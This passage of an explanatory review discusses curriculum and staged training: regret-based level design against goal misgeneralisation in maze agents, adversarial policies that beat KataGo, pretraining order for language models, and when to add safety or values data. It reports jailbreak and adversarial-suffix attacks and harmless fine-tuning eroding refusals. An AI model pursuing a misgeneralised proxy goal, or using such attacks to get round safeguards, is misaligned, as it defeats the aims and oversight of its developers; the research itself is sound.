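of a possible reward of 1 on average. The theorem says that training *can* settle on the wrong goal, not that it will. A cheese-seeking mouse would also be within the tolerance, and the theorem is silent on which of the two training finds.

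The second theorem concerns regret. Every agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward in use, whatever mixture of mazes it meets. The proof is short. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single ideal mouse could behave perfectly in all of them, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A mouse within the tolerance therefore has a regret of at most ε in the worst maze, and its average regret over any collection of mazes can't exceed its regret in the worst one:

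average regret in use ≤ worst-case regret ≤ 0 + ε

With the same numbers, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret above 0.8 in some maze where the cheese is elsewhere. The second process can select that maze every time, however rare it was in the original data. This regret far exceeds the tolerance of 0.01, so training can't stop there. A near-optimal mouse might still favour the corner where the resulting regret is below 0.01, but it can't lose more than that on average.

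The theorems use the same ε for both kinds of training, which makes regret-based training look better than it may be in practice. Coming within 1% of the best average is much easier than coming within 1% of the best possible result in every maze. The second theorem describes what successful regret-based training would achieve, but doesn't show that any known method succeeds. For example, if the second process finds a maze whose regret is up to 0.05 below the true worst case, the guarantee weakens from 0.01 to 0.06.

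As with the earlier bounds, the order of the mazes plays no part in this guarantee.

### Results against domain randomisation

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games: the cheese maze, a maze in which a dish usually marked the cheese's position, and a version of the keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested every agent on levels nearly all of which distinguished the goals.

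Domain randomisation sampled levels at the given rate. Two regret-based methods stored high-regret levels for training. The simpler one, PLR, could only reuse randomly sampled levels, while ACCEL could also make altered copies of them. The alterations moved walls or the mouse's starting position but never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In the cheese maze and in keys and chests, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals. In the dish game, the threshold was about 1%. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the cheese maze at 1%, and some learned it at much lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values was robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

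As expected, the regret-based methods did better because they trained on distinguishing levels much more often than random sampling did. The benefit therefore came from changing the mixture of training levels. Domain randomisation also worked once distinguishing levels were common enough, so an engineer who knew which levels mattered could presumably include more of them from the start. The curriculum's advantage is that it can find these levels without anyone specifying the proxy goal.

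Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long, because the methods had to test levels as well as train on them. Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. In the dish game, with one distinguishing level in 1,000, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps, which fits the theory if longer training means a smaller tolerance. When distinguishing levels were rarer, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

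The dish game probably exaggerates how readily agents learn the wrong goal. To encourage the agent to follow the dish, the researchers gave it six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, every method was fairly robust, including domain randomisation. The theorem allows the wrong goal in both versions, so which goal the agent learns depends heavily on which is easier to learn.

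### What regret-based training still misses

The regret-based methods also failed in some cases. When no training level distinguished the goals, agents trained with PLR and the standard version of ACCEL learned the wrong goal. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then. In the cheese maze, some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

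The most serious failure came from estimating regret. Calculating exact regret requires solving each level, which was possible in these small games but isn't in most real tasks. The practical estimate was the agent's best score on a level minus its recent average. If an agent has never done well on a level, both numbers are low and so is the estimate, even when the true regret is high. In keys and chests, the agent was unlikely to score highly on distinguishing levels by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

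Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that this is a wider problem. They worked with a simulated robot that finds its way using distance readings, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from ones it never solved to ones it always solved. They then compared the two most common regret estimates with how much the robot could still learn from each level, which they measured as

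learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the robot's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero if the robot always or never succeeds. One regret estimate had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. The other had a weak correlation with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave priority to levels the robot had mastered. Much of the training was therefore wasted.

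Rutherford and colleagues test the agent on thousands of random levels and train it on those with the highest learnability. This method beat PLR, ACCEL and domain randomisation in four environments. They also found that true regret works well where it can be calculated, so their results are evidence against the estimates of regret, not against the theory behind using it.

Learnability might be a poor guide to which levels expose a wrong goal, though. If a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese in some maze, its success rate p is zero, so learnability is also zero, even though regret is at its highest. If the mouse happens to reach the cheese about half the time, as the CoinRun agents did with the coin, learnability is close to its maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability-based curricula as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

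### When regret cannot fall any further

The second theorem assumes that the agent can see everything that matters about its situation. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it can't. An agent comes to a T-junction where the goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in another, and the two mazes look identical. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can do no better than guess, which gets 0 on average, while an agent that knew where the goal was would get 1. Its regret is therefore 1, and more training can't lower it.

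Suppose the agent must also learn ordinary mazes, which it can see properly and which give a reward of 0.9. Regret on these mazes is at most 0.9, so the second process keeps selecting the T-junctions. The agent's worst-case regret is already as low as it can be, even if it never learns to solve an ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding a term to the tolerance:

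loss in use ≤ ε + (unavoidable worst-case regret − unavoidable regret in use)

If the agent will meet only ordinary mazes, the extra term is 1 − 0 = 1. The agent can lose at most 0.9, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on its loss.

Beukman and colleagues address this by keeping the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations it already handles as well as possible, then looking for the highest regret among the rest, and repeating. The original guarantee still holds, and the worst case elsewhere can only improve. Their algorithm clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training when much of the regret was unavoidable.

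A learner that has stopped learning well may cause a similar stall. On their most complex physics tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved and was unlikely to learn from. They did not show that the regret on those levels was unavoidable.

Outside simulated mazes, it also matters whether the trainer can create the situations that distinguish the goals and reward the agent correctly in them. Moving cheese is easy in a simulator, but a trainer who forgot that the cheese could be elsewhere may also have written a reward that is incorrect when the cheese is moved. *CoinRun* reports a method that may require less of the trainer. Its agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, without any reward information there, and went back for coins that the standard agent missed. The method still needed access to the new levels.

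### Superhuman Go programs with a weakness

The board game Go offers a harder test of adaptive curricula. KataGo, a leading Go program, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Idealised forms of this self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo became far stronger than any human player, so one might expect it to be close to that ideal.

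In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and repeated the attack. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired program when KataGo didn't look ahead, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker, so it was not good at Go in general. Human experts learned to use the same trick, which also worked against other superhuman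 Go programs.

This is a failure of skill, not of goals, since nothing suggests that KataGo had learned a goal other than winning. It matters here because self-play is a very successful adaptive curriculum and still left a large weakness. A program that plays only against itself gets little practice in positions that its own style of play rarely produces. Wang and colleagues' attacker searched for the positions where KataGo did worst, which is closer to regret-based design, but only after KataGo had been trained.

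The attacker also needed a curriculum, because it began with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the finished KataGo. The researchers started it against an earlier, weaker version and moved to stronger versions and deeper search as its win rate rose. As with the robots, staging made the task learnable, but it did not make the attacker a robust player.

KataGo's developers responded by adding hand-written positions that featured the ring attack to its training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from these positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result by training new attackers, which beat the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. One of them won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, using an entirely different trick in which KataGo repeatedly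 gave away two stones. This trick held up less well than the ring attack when KataGo searched more deeply.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to largely repair the CoinRun agents, but adding positions to KataGo's training did not make it secure. This may be partly because the added positions were a smaller share of the training. The CoinRun researchers also needed to vary only the coin's position, and they knew it. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo's developers could add positions only for the kinds of weakness that somebody had already found.

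## Does staging help language models under shift?

Developers already train large language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected text near the end of pretraining, usually while the learning rate falls. In post-training, the model learns to imitate example conversations and often then undergoes reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

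The success of these models doesn't show that the order helps. Each stage adds new data, and often a new objective and learning rate, and developers rarely train a second model on all the same material mixed together for comparison. Reinforcement learning would be hard to mix in from the start, because a model that can't yet write a sentence would get almost no reward. But example conversations are text, so developers can add them to pretraining.

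### Reordering the pretraining text

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models to test whether the order of pretraining text matters. In the simplest experiment, they sorted 10 billion tokens of web text from easy to hard by one of six measures, such as document length or variety of vocabulary, and trained a model with half a billion weights on it. They trained a comparison model of the same size on the same text in random order.

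Five of the six orders gave higher average scores than the shuffled model on eight standard tests for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. After that the lead shrank, and by the end most of the models were level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead. The model that started with the least varied vocabulary did best. Its peak score was 1.8% higher than the shuffled model's, and it needed 17.9% fewer steps.

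Easy text might help just because it is cleaner. To test this, the researchers took three curricula whose scores had peaked early, collected the text each model had seen up to its peak, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat the ordinary shuffled model, so part of the benefit came from leaving out the hardest text. They still did worse than the models that had seen the same text in order, but the researchers had stopped those ordered runs at their peak, which gave them an advantage.

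In another experiment, the ordered and shuffled models both continued on new text in random order after the first 10 billion tokens. The model that had started with the vocabulary curriculum stayed ahead by 2.6%, or by 3.5% if it continued from its best point instead of its last. When the researchers extended training to 100 billion tokens, it was still about 3 points ahead. They also kept the learning rate constant. Few of the experiments on staged vision had either a shared final phase or a constant learning rate.

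This is good evidence that an ordered start can have a lasting effect on speed and ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show that the effect extends to robustness. The test scores were also low, and some were no better than guessing. A model with half a billion weights got 19% on a four-choice science test and 49% on a two-choice test of common sense.

Wu and colleagues found that showing image classifiers easy examples first helped when training was short or labels were wrong. Language models usually see each text only once or a few times, and web text is full of errors, which may be why order matters more for them.

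Child-like curricula have done less well. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by the early teens. Much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children. Many teams in the first round tried a curriculum, and the organisers concluded that most of these attempts failed, although a few brought modest gains. The winners of the two main tracks had changed the network's design instead. Most of the tests measured grammar and language understanding, so these results too are weak evidence about robustness.

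### Good text last

The end of training may matter more than the beginning. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, reordered a fixed set of a billion tokens by scores that earlier researchers had given each text to help select good training data. Low-to-high order therefore means roughly from poor text to good text, not from easy to hard. These are the average accuracies of models with 160 million weights on eight standard tests:

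| Order of the same text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 37.1% |
| High-scoring text first | 37.1% |
| Low to high | 37.6% |
| Low-scoring text first, high-scoring text last | 38.3% |
| High-scoring text both first and last | 38.3% |
| Low to high, in two rounds | 38.2% |
| Low to high, in 100 rounds | 37.0% |
| Best combined method | 38.8% |

Ending training with high-scoring text helped whether the model had started with good or poor text, but starting with high-scoring text made no difference. This looks more like the tendency of networks to do best on what they were trained on last than a benefit from an easy start, since the standard tests resemble good educational text more than they resemble the rest of the web.

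A strict low-to-high order also caused forgetting. The model's predictions of the lowest-scoring tenth of the text improved quickly at first, then got worse in the second half of training, when it saw only high-scoring text. When the researchers instead divided the text into three rounds, each running from low to high, this decline did not occur. The rounds gave some of the benefit of replay without repeating any text. Loosening the low-to-high order by shuffling neighbouring texts raised its accuracy from 37.6% to 38.2%.

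The advantage persisted in larger models. Models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, scored 50.1% with the best combined method and 47.7% with random order. Dai and colleagues also report lower loss on text from a different collection, which is a mild distribution shift. But they don't compare this with the loss on the original collection, so the models may just have been better in general. They also tested the models after adding random noise to the weights, which measures robustness to damaged weights, not to unfamiliar text.

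### From school problems to competition problems

Reinforcement learning offers a stronger reason to use a curriculum. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the software gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, all the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A curriculum can avoid wasting practice on problems that are still too hard, as curricula do for robots.

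Skywork AI's *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about pictures. Skywork AI trained it first on school mathematics problems of medium difficulty, then on competition problems. During the second stage, the model's reward on the hard problems kept rising, but its accuracy on medium ones fell significantly, and its results on some logic and physics questions fluctuated or stopped improving. Skywork AI suggests that the strategies the model learned for hard problems conflicted with the reasoning that medium ones require.

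The failure affected both ordinary accuracy on the medium problems and transfer to other subjects. But the report gives no result for a model trained on a mix of both kinds of problem. Forgetting could explain the drop in accuracy on medium problems, since the second stage no longer included them. The learning rate may also have contributed, because the model's behaviour became unstable in the second stage at the higher of the two rates.

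The training method used in a stage can also affect robustness. Skywork AI trained one copy of the model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and another by having it imitate worked solutions. The two copies scored similarly on familiar mathematics questions, at 77.2% and 75.9%. On college-level questions from many subjects, the reinforcement learning copy scored 74.5% and the imitation copy scored 65.4%, below the model's 68.1% before either kind of training.

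A final training stage on 20 subjects raised the 74.5% to 76.0% when it changed only the connector, which links the vision and language networks. When it changed the other parts as well, the figure fell to 69.7%. Kumar and colleagues had also shown, in their work on distorted features, that fine-tuning fewer weights can preserve what a model has learned.

### A fixed order against staged feedback

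In *From Imitation to Discrimination*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a fixed easy-to-hard order with ordinary training and with their own method, CAPO. To set the fixed order, they let the model try each problem 16 times and sorted the problems by its success rate. CAPO stages the feedback instead of the problems. The model first learns only from attempts with a positive advantage, and after a preset point it learns from the others too. The idea comes from research on children, who first imitate and later learn from correction.

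All the models in the table have 7 billion weights. The last column is the average over six mathematics tests, including AMC, where the fixed order gained most over ordinary GRPO.

| Training | AMC | Other five tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 52.5% | 48.9% | 49.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.0% | 49.2% | 51.8% |
| Difficulty adapted to the model (ADARFT) | 55.0% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
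| CAPO | 65.0% | 51.7% | 53.9% |

Nearly all the benefit of the fixed order came from AMC, a test of only 40 problems, where the model solved five more. Its average on the other tests rose by just 0.2 points. ADARFT, which chooses problems to suit the model's current skill, did worse on average than ordinary training, so adapting to the learner does not always help.

To test performance under distribution shift, Yang and colleagues gave two sets of science questions to models trained only on mathematics. CAPO averaged 52.8%, 3.8 points more than ordinary GRPO. The improvement was 1.4 points on school science and 6.2 points on graduate-level science, though the graduate-level set had only 198 questions. They did not report the fixed order's scores on these questions, so the result doesn't show that CAPO works better on unfamiliar subjects than a fixed curriculum does.

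CAPO also raised this model's average on mathematics by 3.9 points, almost exactly as much, so it may have improved the model's reasoning in general without increasing its effective robustness. The comparison also lacks a shuffled control, which would spread the steps that use only positive feedback throughout training instead of putting them first.

### Polynomials one degree at a time

Web text and competition problems are too messy to show exactly what a model has learned. Naim and colleagues used a cleaner task involving polynomials. Their small transformers failed when the coefficients were much larger than in training, and the researchers tested whether this failure depended on the order in which polynomials of different degrees appeared in training.

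One network trained only on polynomials of degree 5. Another trained on degrees 1 to 5 in turn, with 100,000 steps on each. A third skipped the even degrees, and a fourth trained on degree 1 and then on degree 9. The researchers tested all four on degrees 1 to 8, with coefficients up to ten times as large as in training.

The schedules changed which polynomials the networks got most wrong. Schedules with gaps sometimes did better on the degrees in between, even with larger coefficients, but degrees above those in training remained difficult. No schedule removed the sharp rise in error as the coefficients grew, so none made the networks robust to that shift.

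It does not show whether order matters, though. The networks were trained on different sets of degrees, and none was trained on a mix of degrees. Some also forgot the early degrees after moving on to later ones. Naim and colleagues point out that only a mixed run could distinguish forgetting from a failure to generalise.

Training on numbers between −5 and 5 instead of between −1 and 1 had a clearer effect. On straight lines with coefficients up to ten times as large as in the original training, it cut the average squared error from 27 to 1.6, although many of those coefficients still lay outside the wider range. On small coefficients, the error rose from almost nothing to 0.01. Training on numbers between −100 and 100 failed, with errors above 2,000 even on lines well inside that range. As with robots, too much variety from the start can prevent learning. Widening the range gradually might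 have helped, but the curricula in this experiment changed the degree instead.

### When to introduce safety data

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in post-training. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data are harmless, so some researchers want to teach it earlier. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning but has much less effect on behaviour learned in pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites similar evidence for safety training. But pretraining also involves far more data than fine-tuning, so behaviour learned there may last longer because of the amount of training rather than its timing.

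In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when pretraining began to include safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. One model got this data from the start, one after 20% of pretraining, one after 60%, and one never. Before any safety data was added, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated safe.

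The researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Straight after pretraining, the safest models were those that began receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through, and the least safe was the one that received none. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, starting at about 20% gave the best protection under ordinary text generation. This favours staging over mixing in safety data from the start.

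The best starting point changed when the researchers generated text with a search that dropped continuations likely to lead to a marker for harmful content, which had been included in some training pages. The search worked best when the model had seen the markers from the beginning of training, and this remained true after the mathematics fine-tuning. But against attacks that add a string of characters chosen to defeat a particular model, it worked better when the markers were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training.

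Sam and colleagues did not equalise exposure to safety data. The model that started on it 60% of the way through training had only two fifths as many training steps with it as the model that had it from the start. They argue that amount can't explain everything, because more safety data did not always make a model safer. But amount could still matter if there is a best amount, beyond which more safety data does harm. The error ranges for ordinary generation come from sampling each trained model five times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

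### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure more carefully in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They had another model write first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment applied a written set of values, called a constitution, to the text before it. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

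The researchers trained one model with 3 billion weights on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. They gave another model no comments until midtraining, when they showed it all the commented documents again but trained it only on the comments. By the end of midtraining, both models had trained on the same tokens. Both then had identical post-training on 300,000 conversations that expressed the same values.

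On hard questions about the constitution, the model with comments throughout scored 14 points higher than the model with late comments. The researchers also tested both on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 points less often than the model with late comments, which did no better than a model without comments. With smaller models and less text, the two differences were about 7 and 4 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. The researchers scored the probability each model gave to the possible answers, not its free-form answers.

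Against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, however, late comments worked as well as comments throughout pretraining, or slightly better. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent practice strengthens refusals.

They conclude that values should be present from the start. But their winning schedule was the mixed one, which included comments throughout pretraining, while the staged one added them at the end. The experiment therefore suggests that mixing values into all of pretraining teaches them better than adding them at the end. It can't show whether early values would survive if the comments stopped. A third model, with all its comments in the first tenth of pretraining, would test that.

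Timing may not explain the whole difference either. The learning rate falls during midtraining, so late comments could change the weights less. The late model also learned the comments without training again on the documents around them. In a separate test with smaller models, the benefit on questions about the constitution nearly disappeared when the researchers trained on the comments but not on the harmful documents they were attached to. Learning the document and the comment together may matter as much as learning them early.

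### What survives later training

Minder and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models made worse choices in the dilemmas and followed the constitution less well, but those with comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. They had also done better before the fine-tuning, so this doesn't by itself show that they lost less. Their refusals weren't clearly better preserved than those of the other models. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the fine-tuning and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. Replaying 3,000 safety examples among the chemistry ones largely restored both values and refusals in every model.

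Another test gives better evidence that some of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never did. But the benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations expressed the same values in the same style. Values learned early can therefore survive post-training but have little effect on behaviour if post-training doesn't connect them to the assistant.

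*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the opposite effect of timing in models that had not yet had post-training. Synthetic data encouraging either good or bad behaviour by AI systems changed the models' rate of misaligned answers less when it was spread throughout training than when it came only in the last 9% or the last 1%. The two late schedules used the same 500 million tokens. Recent exposure to the data could explain this result too, and a large effect straight after pretraining may not last.

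Evidence on how long values taught late in training last is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several recent experiments. In one, training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour in unfamiliar tests of AI agents, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model later trained on reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in more realistic conversations and tasks. A third found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure after fine-tuning.
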